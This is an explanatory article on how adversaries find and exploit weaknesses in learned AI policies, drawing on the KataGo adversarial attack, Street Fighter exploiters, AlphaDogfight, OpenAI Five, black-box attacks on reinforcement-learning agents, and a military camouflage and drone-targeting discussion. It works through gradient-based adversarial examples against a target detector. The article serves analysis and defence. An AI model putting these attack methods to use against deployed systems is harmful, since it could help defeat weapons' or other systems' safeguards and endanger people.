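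League training, which DeepMind developed for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, includes opponents trained to exploit weaknesses. Main agents train against themselves and past versions of every agent in the league, main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters train to find weaknesses in the whole population. The exploiters can find only the weaknesses their training methods lead them to, and the search ends when the training budget runs out.

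DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022 for the board game Stratego, is designed to directly stop the cycle in which each side keeps adapting to the other. It penalises each side for moving away from a reference policy, which dampens this cycle until both sides settle. The settled policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, this leads to an equilibrium without a large population of opponents.

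Simpler methods can still produce very strong players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in an online strategy game by a policy trained only against its current self. But a program that beats every human champion can still lose to an unusual strategy that no champion plays.

Exploitability is difficult to measure. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tested trained poker agents against an equilibrium player in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of the game, and they nearly broke even. That is a good sign, but it does not show that they are hard to exploit. In the route game with equal stakes, even a defender who always guards the north breaks even against an attacker who tosses a coin, because a random attacker does not take advantage of the habit. A proper test needs the opponent that best exploits the policy, and *FootsiesGym* (2026) points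 out that calculating exploitability directly soon becomes intractable as games grow. Researchers therefore train an opponent and see how much it wins, which shows that the policy is at least that exploitable.

### An exploiter for every policy

Ding (2026) reports such a test in *Reinforcement Learning*, using the video game Street Fighter II and a benchmark introduced in *FightLadder* (2024). Both players controlled the same character, Ryu. The policies received the same screen view as a human player and could perform Ryu's special moves with a single action.

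Ding's team trained policies by five methods, each starting from a policy that had practised against the game's hardest built-in opponent. They froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained a new policy against it, from the other side of the screen, until the new policy's results stopped improving. They repeated this three times. They also tested the starting policy, which had never trained against another learner. The figures are for policies playing on the left and right of the screen. The ratings use the Elo system, as in chess, where a 400-point lead predicts about ten wins for every loss.

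| Training method | Best rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice against the built-in opponent only | not rated | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Both sides learn independently | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| The same, with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
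| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

The exploiter beat all of them. Ding measures exploitability by the exploiter's win rate. An equal opponent would win half the time, so 0.5 must be subtracted from these figures to compare them with the route game. That leaves values between 0.38 and 0.50, where 0.50 is the worst possible. Ding concludes that none of the methods came close to an equilibrium.

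More elaborate training made the policies much stronger but only slightly harder to exploit. On the left, the league policy is rated 603 points above the fictitious self-play policy, a gap that predicts it would beat that policy 97 per cent of the time. Yet the exploiter's win rate fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. The hand-coded built-in opponent was rated 1395 and 1541 and could beat most of the trained policies in the final comparison.

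People also exploited the policies without training a network. The policies put up some resistance, such as blocking when a person attacked, but a player who stayed in a defensive posture and threw well-timed low kicks could beat them fairly consistently. This tactic is simple enough to describe in a sentence, even though the policies had no compact rule behind them and nobody could have found the tactic by reading their weights.

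*FootsiesGym* reports a similarly odd result in a simpler fighting game. Its trained policies became more skilful but also more reactive, and they failed to keep a high win rate against an opponent that stood still.

The Street Fighter exploiter had far better conditions than a wartime enemy would. Its target never changed, it could lose any number of rounds, and it fought in the real game rather than an imitation. Ding's team also trained everything on a single server, so a developer with more computing power might produce a policy that is harder to exploit. But more computing power may not be enough, since researchers have beaten even a superhuman Go program by training an adversary against it.

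### The dogfighter that kept flying at its opponent

In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a fighter pilot had a few minutes to work out a learned policy's tactics while fighting it. Eight teams trained agents for simulated gun fights between two F-16s, and Heron Systems' agent, Falco, won. On 20 August, Falco fought an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, and beat him in all five fights (DARPA, 2020).

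Falco's tactics were repetitive. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that it manoeuvred hard from the outset to take high-angle gunshots, often with the two aircraft nose to nose. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) compares its earlier fights to playing chicken. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by contest organisers DeMay, White and colleagues, attributes the 5–0 result to quick kills at the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters meet.

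Banger soon saw the pattern. "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," he said between fights, according to The Next Web (2020), and he planned to get in closer or stay clear of the area in front of Falco's nose. In the last fight he turned sharply out of the plane of the engagement and took the fight down towards the ground. Heron's Ben Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit an old weakness. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had gone below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, but the company had worked on this before the final. Banger survived longer than before but still lost.

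Banger could predict Falco fairly well but had no good way to counter what he predicted. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that a commentator credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability", and an opponent that can hit from almost any angle loses little by attacking head-on every time. Banger's own habits may have been a greater disadvantage. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot from nearly head-on. He told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable taking such a shot, and that "the AI would exploit that". Like the North Vietnamese controllers in 1967, he had learned a routine that an opponent could use against him.

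The set-up favoured Falco, which had perfect information about both aircraft and no real gun to fire. It did damage by keeping a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long on its target. But the organisers did not let the agents learn during the event, whereas Banger could, though he had only about ten minutes. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the AI agents. That would be a much better test, because many people could probe the same policy at leisure.

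Bell said that training against a league of 102 different agents had made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent it met, and Falco did win every match. But Lockheed Martin's agent scored 4 kills to Falco's 16 in the final, so Falco could lose a single fight. No opponent in the contest was trained against a frozen copy of Falco, so nobody can say whether its exploitability was closer to 0.1 or 0.5.

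One of the organisers' own agents was a small hand-coded program rather than a learned policy. It recognised the state of the fight and chose a response. When an opponent closed in from behind, for example, it could brake hard to make them overshoot. An opponent who knew this rule might hang back, wait for the braking and then shoot at a slow target. Falco's head-on attack was about as easy to recognise, but much harder to exploit.

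Later flights in real aircraft produced closer results. AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and DARPA's programme manager said the flights differed in some ways from the simulations, according to Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft during a dogfight at Edwards Air Force Base (Fortune, 2024). He said afterwards that the AI and a pilot with over 2,000 flight hours were "roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

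The agents and the aircraft were different in 2020 and 2024, and the testers put safety first, so we can't conclude that pilots had learned to exploit the AI in between. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers could also alter an agent and load it from a laptop beside the aircraft. An opponent might therefore not face the same policy twice.

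Aptima, a contractor, led research for a US Air Force project that tested seven AI opponents for training pilots. Its *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot* reports that an agent could be good in one flight scenario and bad in another, so Aptima proposes using the best agent for each. An enemy facing one of these agents would choose the scenario it handles worst.

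### The price of deliberate randomness

An owner can make a weapon less predictable by having it choose at random, but this also makes it harder for friendly forces to work with. Suppose two interceptors guard three routes. If they always guard the same two, the attacker can take the third and get through every time. If they share a secret random draw each night that leaves one route open, the attacker finds it one time in three. If each draws separately, they sometimes choose the same route, and any given route is open with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. The interceptors therefore need a shared draw, which requires either a radio link that the enemy may jam or a list made before take-off that the enemy may capture.

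Pilots value predictability in a partner for the same reason. Banger imagined a wingman that had learned his assumptions well enough to predict his next move with 98 or 99 per cent probability. He would presumably want to be able to predict the wingman too.

Randomness also makes testing slower. Testers need only one run to see what a policy without randomness does with a given input. If a random policy takes a disastrous action once in a thousand runs, a hundred runs from the same starting point will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Recording the random numbers lets them replay a failure they have found, but doesn't help them find it.

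UNIDIR distinguishes how consistently a system performs from how well people can anticipate its particular actions. The coin-tossing defender performs consistently, conceding 0.5 on average against any attacker, but even its own commander cannot predict which route it will guard. In a legal review, states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, which is difficult if they cannot predict what the weapon will do.

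Owners can reduce these drawbacks by limiting what they randomize. If the weapon chooses at random only among routes, altitudes or arrival times that testers and lawyers have approved individually, the adversary still has no fixed pattern to exploit. The weapon should not decide at random whether an object is a lawful target. Owners want it to make that decision the same way every time, so an adversary who finds an input that produces the wrong decision can expect to use it again.

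## How many trials does an adversary need to find a weakness?

The number of attempts an adversary needs to find such an input depends on how the system makes its decisions. Suppose an air-defence gun fires only when ten conditions hold, such as a minimum speed, a maximum height and no friend code, and the adversary can change each one without disturbing the others. Once a decoy has drawn fire, the adversary knows it met all ten. They can then fly ten more decoys, each differing from it in one respect, and see which changes stop the gun from firing. Finding each exact threshold takes a few more flights.

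If the conditions interact, as speed and distance do in the trained ship's gun, changing them one at a time can mislead the adversary. Ten yes-or-no features combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a camera image has far more than ten features.

An adversary with no idea where to look might try inputs at random. If the system fails on one input in a million, they will need a million attempts on average. At 20 attempts a day, this takes 137 years. In a simulator that runs 1,000 a second, it takes 17 minutes. (To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one failure, they need about three million attempts, which means 410 years or 50 minutes.)

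Few adversaries would search so blindly. The inventors of the flare knew that the missile homed in on heat, so they didn't have to test objects at random. A good guess can replace many trials, but the adversary still has to check whether it is right.

### Telling a good trick from luck

Weapons sometimes miss for ordinary reasons, so a single miss proves little. Suppose that attack drones hit 60 per cent of the vehicles they attack, and that a new paint pattern might cut this to 30 per cent. The usual formula for the number of engagements needed with the pattern, and again without it, is

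$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1=0.6$, $p_2=0.3$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.45. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The answer is 42, so the adversary needs 42 engagements with painted vehicles and 42 with plain ones. At these hit rates, the drones will hit about 38 of the 84 vehicles during the test, although they might have attacked most of them anyway.

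The number depends on how much the pattern lowers the hit rate. Detecting a drop from 60 to 50 per cent takes about 390 engagements in each group. If a pattern stops every hit, about five engagements are enough, because five misses in a row would happen by luck only 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). An adversary who tries many patterns also has to allow for false alarms. The 5 per cent significance threshold is split between chance rises and chance falls in the hit rate, so about one useless pattern in 40 will seem to help.

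Still, at 20 engagements a day, an army can run the 84 engagements needed to test a specific idea in less than five days, while finding a one-in-a-million failure by chance would take it 137 years. The hard part is getting the idea, and the best-documented case of a machine finding one comes from the board game Go.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to surround territory and can capture enemy stones by enclosing them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. It plays better when it takes more search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo was as good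 as a weak professional when it used no search, and better than any human when it used more than 128 steps per move.

The attack on KataGo used grey-box access, meaning the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker trained. The attacker was an adversarial policy, a way of playing that makes one particular opponent blunder. It began as a much smaller network with random weights and trained on games against KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

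An attacker that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo that the project had published. Whenever the attacker was winning more than half of its games, they gave it a stronger version to play. Later they raised the threshold to three quarters and increased the amount of search KataGo did.

The attacker's first successful trick was to make KataGo stop playing too soon. A game of Go ends when both sides pass. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones in areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and under the scoring rules for computer play KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but KataGo won only three.

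This pass attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. But once KataGo used 32 search steps per move, the attacker could no longer beat it.

The researchers then added a hand-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new attacker that found a much more serious weakness in the patched program. The new attacker gives up most of the board and leaves a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker encloses the ring and then captures it. KataGo could often save the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find. But its network typically put its chance of winning above 99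 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which rarely occur in normal games.

This cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days, or about three weeks on a hundred GPUs, which is 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player. At ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, has records of games at both settings.

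The attacker wins by exploiting one weakness in one kind of opponent, and is otherwise bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it settled at a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

The pass attack took about 92,000 training games and the cyclic attack about 1.01 million. At 20 games a day, these would have taken 13 and 138 years. These figures understate how much the attacker relied on its access to KataGo, because it also consulted KataGo's network many times while planning each move. But some of the training only refined an attack that already worked, since a version of the cyclic attacker with about half of the final training won 94 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 steps.

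Some weaknesses could be found without training an adversary. One earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. Random moves near the edge of the board won 45 per cent of games against the newer network when it played black without search. None of these crude methods worked well once the newer network had even four search steps per move. Finding the flaw that persisted at superhuman strength took a million games.

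Using the flaw took far less effort than finding it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He placed a small group as bait, let the program surround it, enclosed the resulting ring, and held enough of the rest of the board to win once he captured the ring. Like the low kicks that beat the Street Fighter policies, this method can be described in a few sentences, even though it defeats a complex policy.

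The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not practised on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Even these few wins are notable, because the best human players almost never beat these programs and the attacker was still planning as if its opponent were KataGo. Pelrine, who could adjust, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps, and other people have since used the idea against ELF OpenGo and several other programs. Attackers can also be trained against programs other than KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that another group trained one against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and won 65 per cent of games at 800 search steps.

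KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either flaw before them. This is striking, because anyone could download the program and play it without limit. But most users wanted a sparring partner or an analyst for their own games. They had little reason to play hundreds of moves of terrible Go to see what would happen. Years of public use are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. (KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions.)

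### Four days against OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI opened its system OpenAI Five to the public, and people looked for weaknesses in it. The system had just beaten the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy the main building in each other's base. It had learned over ten months, mainly by playing itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the trial was meant to test whether creative or unusual play could exploit the system consistently.

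Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. Twenty-nine of them won a total of 42 games, so OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent. This somewhat overstates its strength, because 3,140 of its wins were games that people abandoned, in some cases before the fighting began. Without those games, people won about 1 per cent. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the system's learning during the event, so the public, like the Go attacker, faced an opponent that did not change.

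People had little success against the bot at first. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 459 games passed before a human won. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said players had pooled their findings but nobody found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". This is probably the best public evidence that a learned policy can be harder for people to exploit than a hand-coded one, although the company that built the bot made that judgement.

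One team came close to a reliable exploit. It won 10 of the 42 games that humans won, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team used split-pushing throughout, a strategy in which players attack along different routes instead of fighting as a group. Even a team that normally won half its games would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so this team had very likely found something that OpenAI Five handled badly. Yet only three other teams won three in a row, so either the strategy took unusual skill or the event ended before others learned it.

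The people in this trial used far fewer games than the Go attacker, a few thousand between all of them, because they already understood Dota 2. They could guess that a defender might struggle to be in several places at once, whereas the Go attacker had to begin with random moves. But their search was also tiny compared with the system's own training. All its games with the public came to 10.7 years of play, which GamesBeat equates to about 12 minutes of training. (The same article says that the system trained on 180 years of play a day, which would make it nearer an hour and a half.)

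Wang's team trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, but Berner's team did not report doing this with OpenAI Five. A crowd could not easily beat OpenAI Five in its four-day public trial, though it may still have a flaw that would take a million games to find. KataGo had such a flaw throughout years of play against people.

### Attacks with less access

An adversary normally cannot query an enemy weapon's network on chosen inputs. Since 2025, researchers have tried to make attacks work with less information about the victim. Their results come from games and simulators, and each method relaxes some requirements but keeps others that would be hard to meet in a war.

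In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker that does not need the victim's weights or architecture, or any way to tamper with its inputs. It only shares an environment with the victim. Early in training, an attacker scored only on winning gets little guidance on how to exploit a particular opponent. The researchers therefore have a language model write several scoring formulas, train an attacker briefly on each, and have another language model pick the most effective formula as the starting point for the next round. In a simulated sumo match, a formula can reward the attacker for unbalancing the victim as well as for pushing it out of the ring. The method also identifies moments when a random action by the victim would harm it most, and concentrates training on them. But the victim must stay fixed, and the attacker must see what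 the victim sees, which for a weapon would mean having its sensor feed.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers that take no part in the victim's task. They are bystanders, such as neutral units in the strategy game StarCraft II or other cars on a simulated road, and they disturb the victim indirectly by how they move. The attackers have no access to the victim's score, so the researchers built a substitute from damage to the victim and delay in its task, which an outsider can see. The bystanders cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenarios.

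This attack needs less knowledge but still many trials. On one map, training took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million under an older scoring method. At 20 episodes a day, 2 million would take 274 years.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes a way to attack teams of cooperating agents with very little data. The attacker records what the agents observe and trains a network to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates. The attacker then adds small errors to the observations, chosen to make them as inconsistent with each other as possible. For instance, two interceptors chasing the same target might each see it in a different place. Recordings from as few as 1,000 time steps can be enough, and the attacker never has to see how the agents react. A cruder version needs no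 recordings and pushes the agents' observations in unrelated directions.

However, the attacker must be able to alter the agents' sensor readings. Andam and colleagues assume this ability and compare it to faking satellite-navigation signals. An adversary who can do this to several drones at once already has a powerful weapon against them, whether or not their policies are learned. *SEBA* (2025) makes a similar assumption for agents that act on camera images. It is designed to need few interactions, because finding an effective change to the image by repeated queries is impractical when each query requires running the agent again. It was tested on Atari games and simulated robots.

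These methods weaken the protection that secrecy gives a learned policy, since an adversary can do a lot of damage without seeing the weights. The difficulty of running slow, dangerous trials still helps protect the policy. Attacks that work purely through behaviour learn by practising against the victim, and the attack that needs the least data requires access to the sensors.

### From the simulator to the front line

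Wang's attacker faced an opponent that never changed, got a definite result after every game, and needed only computing time to play a million games. An army under attack by drones has none of these advantages. The drones' owner may update their software partway through a test. At 20 engagements a day, the 84 engagements for the paint pattern would probably fit between two updates, but at three a day they take four weeks and might mix results from different versions. The results are also hard to interpret. A drone that misses may have misidentified its target, but it may also have lost its link, been hit by a gust of wind or had a faulty motor. And when a trick fails, the army may lose a vehicle and its crew.

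A military adversary also lacks weaker versions of its target to practice against. The Go attacker could start with early versions of KataGo that it had some chance of beating, but no army publishes early versions of its targeting software.

A simulator can let an adversary repeat trials easily and score each one clearly. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of OpenAI Five that reinforcement learning needs so much experience that it can be impractical outside a game or simulator, but adds that it trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation and then ran it on a physical robot. Drone research offers similar examples. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an evading drone that learned feints, sudden stops and sharp turns in simulation, while its pursuer learned to anticipate them. *AgilePE* (2026) trained pursuers and evaders by self-play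 and reports that they coped with sensor noise and disturbed air in real flights. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained each new controller against a mixture of frozen opponents and also tested the controllers on real drones.

An adversary could use the same technique to practise escaping an interceptor. But the researchers in these experiments had access to both sides' policies because they had trained them. An adversary can simulate the physics of a chase but doesn't have the interceptor's policy, so it has to train against a stand-in (a surrogate model), which may not share the real interceptor's weaknesses.

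An adversary could avoid much of this problem by buying a copy of the weapon, or by capturing one that still runs. A manufacturer might export the same weapon to several countries, or sell similar tracking software in a civilian drone. The adversary could get one through a middleman, put it on a test bench, point its camera at a screen and show it pictures of vehicles day and night. If it processes 30 pictures a second, a million random ones would take a little over nine hours, compared with 137 years at the front. The copy also wouldn't change as long as the adversary kept it from updating. This is conjecture about weapons based on results from games, and an export version might differ from the one the owner uses.

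An adversary can treat the other side's strike videos as trials it did not have to run, but they can easily mislead. Suppose drones attack 100 painted vehicles and 100 plain ones, hitting 30 of the painted and 60 of the plain, and the drones' owner publishes every hit and no misses. A viewer sees half as many hits on painted vehicles as on plain ones, and cannot tell whether the paint works or there were fewer painted vehicles. Allied analysts had the same difficulty with the German acoustic torpedo, because they rarely heard about the shots that missed. The adversary's own units can supply the missing data by reporting each attack they survive.

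An adversary can screen millions of ideas on a simulator or a purchased copy, then test the few promising ones in combat. If five paint patterns look promising, an army can try each on 42 vehicles and compare them all with the same 42 plain ones. This takes 252 engagements, or about 13 days at 20 a day. The army should assign the patterns at random, since crews who volunteer for new camouflage may also be more likely to park under trees.

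## What does a captured weapon reveal?

An army can get hold of an enemy weapon without a middleman when one fired at it fails to explode. According to a well-known story, Soviet engineers got their first American heat-seeking missile this way.

### The missile in the MiG

Taiwan received its first Sidewinders in 1958, during a crisis with mainland China. Its pilots became the first to shoot down aircraft with them, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. On 28 September, according to We Are The Mighty's *The best Cold War communist military technology was all stolen*, a Sidewinder hit a Chinese MiG-17 and lodged in it without exploding. The pilot got home with it still in place, and the Soviets persuaded China to send the missile to Moscow. Engineers there copied it as the K-13, which entered limited service in 1960 according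 to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024).

The part about the MiG comes mostly from popular histories and deserves some caution. It is much more certain that Soviet engineers had a real Sidewinder to take apart. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, who worked on the copy, called it "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". Its homing head was much smaller than Soviet ones and contained a free-running gyroscope. The missile also had better steering and stabilisation.

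The engineers could learn so much because each part of the seeker had one function. A detector behind a spinning disc turned the flickering heat into an electrical signal, and the electronics steered by the signal's timing. Someone who understood circuits could work out the steering rule by following the signal from part to part. They could measure the width of the seeker's view by moving a lamp in front of it. The detector material, lead sulphide, responds much better to a jet's hot exhaust pipe than to its cooler skin, which is why pilots had to fire early Sidewinders from behind. A flare designer could use the same fact to choose the flare's wavelengths.

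The Soviets examined the captured Sidewinder to copy it, but the same examination can also show how to fool it. Copying had a drawback, since the Americans knew where their own missile failed and could expect a close copy to fail in the same places. The first capture did not meet Soviet needs indefinitely, and in 1967 Manfred Ramminger, a German architect working for the KGB, stole another Sidewinder and got it to the Soviet Union.

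### The drones in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software on the drone had chosen its final target. As Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it.

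They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it looks for an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. On 6 July the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

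Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths are the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine may have done this earlier, since its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024.

The evidence that no person was steering the Molniya is fairly good. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and the recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, though, with nothing trained on board. Better evidence of a trained system came from their Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small robotics computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted them, so investigators could see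 the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* cautioned that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was in the Molniya. The Insider reports that Nvidia has since identified its modules in the New York Times' photographs, which settles what the hardware was, but Nvidia did not confirm the claims about the software. The photographs show other drones, because the newspaper did not publish the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The accounts also differ slightly on the targets. The Insider mentions training on propane tanks, whereas Mint says the computers appeared to have been trained on several types of target, including petrol stations.

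The Zaporizhzhia drones were not rare, though they may have been experimental. Three days before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, said Russia was using the autonomous version in large numbers (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). By late October he was speaking of dozens of attacks a day on that front, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Флеш*.

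### What the files explain

Russian engineers load terrain images onto the drone before the flight so that it can compare them with its camera's view. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes the same arrangement in an earlier Russian drone. A defender who has the images knows roughly where the drone is meant to fly, much as if they had captured a pilot's map. Beskrestnov says that such drones may navigate at night by the lights along main roads, and he has suggested that Ukraine might return to blackouts. Someone could think of this countermeasure from an explanation of how the drones navigate, without having the weights.

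Other parts of a drone can be just as informative. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, lists sources of data on a drone's construction and tactics, including sensors, log files, flight controllers and the phones that operators use as control stations.

The list of object types gives the names of the detector's outputs, such as "propane tank", without defining them. An engineer who hand-coded a rule to attack any propane tank the camera sees would have to define one, perhaps as a white cylinder between two and ten metres long, and a defender who read that definition could paint the tank brown. In a trained detector, the weights determine how much of the tank must be visible, from which side, and whether a water tank also counts, and nobody can work out these criteria by reading the weights.

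The list still helps defenders decide what to protect. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the sheeting works. Ukrainian News' *Gas stations near front lines in Zaporizhzhia Region will be protected* reported in June that protective structures had worked during an attack on one petrol station, but a structure can physically stop a drone without disrupting its image recognition.

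A defender with a working copy of the detector could test the sheeting without risking a tank, by photographing tanks with and without it from the heights and angles at which the drones approach, then comparing the detector's scores. The sheeting might lower the score, do nothing, or even make the tank stand out. If Ukraine has done this test, it has good reason to keep the result secret, and Beskrestnov said that the military would look for countermeasures quietly. So we can't conclude much from the lack of published evidence.

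### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the weights can calculate, for any picture, how much the detector's score for "propane tank" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates for all the pixels is the gradient, written $\nabla_x s(x)$, where $x$ is the picture and $s$ is the score. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the picture, much as developers use the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights during training.

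The simplest attack takes a single step:

$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)$$

Every pixel changes by the same small amount, $\epsilon$. It gets darker if brightness there raises the score and brighter if brightness there lowers it. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced this method in 2014. (They wrote it as a step that increases the model's error, which has the same effect here.)

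A linear detector shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixels,

$$s(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{100{,}000}w_i x_i,$$

with brightness running from 0 to 1, and that the detector reports a tank whenever the score is above zero. The gradient is then simply the list of weights. If their average absolute value is 0.001 and the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, the score falls by

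$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=0.01\times 100{,}000\times 0.001=1.$$

A picture that scored 0.5, and so counted as a tank, now scores −0.5 and no longer counts as one. Most people would not notice the change to the picture, because a hundredth of the brightness range is only two or three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If each pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.01 at the toss of a coin, most of the effects cancel out. With every weight at 0.001 in size, the score typically moves by

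$$0.01\times 0.001\times\sqrt{100{,}000}\approx 0.003,$$

about 300 times less than in the calculated attack. A detector can therefore work well through dust, rain and a cheap lens, and pass every test its makers run in such conditions, yet fail on a picture that someone has altered on purpose.

An attacker who has the weights of a network that detects tanks can run a standard calculation to find an input that misleads it, without knowing what the network looks for in a tank or why the input works. The Soviet engineers, by contrast, had to understand the Sidewinder's circuit before they could work out what would mislead it.

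Real detectors are not linear, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If they have the weights, each recalculation takes only a little longer than running the network, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. An attacker with grey-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score, but for the 307,200 pixels of a modest camera frame, at 30 pictures a second, this takes almost three hours per step. Quicker methods still need many queries, and the attacker may see only a label rather than a score.

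A defender in Zaporizhzhia can change the tank or its surroundings, but not the pixels in a drone's camera. The change must still work as the distance, angle and light vary, so a painted pattern or a decoy is much harder to design than an altered image file. The gradient can still help, because the defender can calculate it over many simulated views at once.

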